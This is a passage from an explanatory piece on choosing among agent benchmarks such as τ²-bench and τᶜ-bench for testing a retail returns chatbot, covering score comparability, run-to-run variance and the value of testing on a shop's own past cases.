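Even this row should be read with care. Three entries come from the older τ-bench because it has been studied for longer. Keren and colleagues scored only the end state, so their 92% isn't quite comparable with a score that also depends on the agent's messages. The last entry comes closest to measuring agreement with real use, but the people involved were only acting as customers. A stronger measure would compare several agents' benchmark scores with the share of real cases each resolves at work.

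Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle returns and exchanges by chat. It needs a test with customers who react, tools that change orders, and a check on both the orders and what the agent tells the customer. T1 is unsuitable, despite its full row of ticks, because its customers follow a script and its tools can't change an order. MCP-Atlas has live servers, but it is also unsuitable because it scores the facts in an answer to a single request. τ²-bench retail fits, even though its tools are coded rather than live and each task has one subject. The shop's agent will also work on one subject, so the shop doesn't need a benchmark with a tick for multi-domain planning.

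The original tasks can rule out weak models but can't reliably separate strong ones. With 114 tasks and one run each, a lead of 92% over 88% has a standard error of about four points. For the finalists, the shop could use τᶜ-bench's retail tasks, though their customers are difficult by design. On those tasks, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 59% to 44% with one customer model and by 61% to 55% with the other. On the original tasks, GPT-5.2 is four points ahead with the first customer model and 18 points behind with the second.

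The shop should therefore run each finalist several times with at least two customer models, and have someone read a sample of the passes and failures. It should also record the cost of each run in the harness it intends to use. It could then test the finalists on a hundred or so of its own past cases, with customers' personal details removed, because no published benchmark contains the shop's rules or its customers' usual requests.
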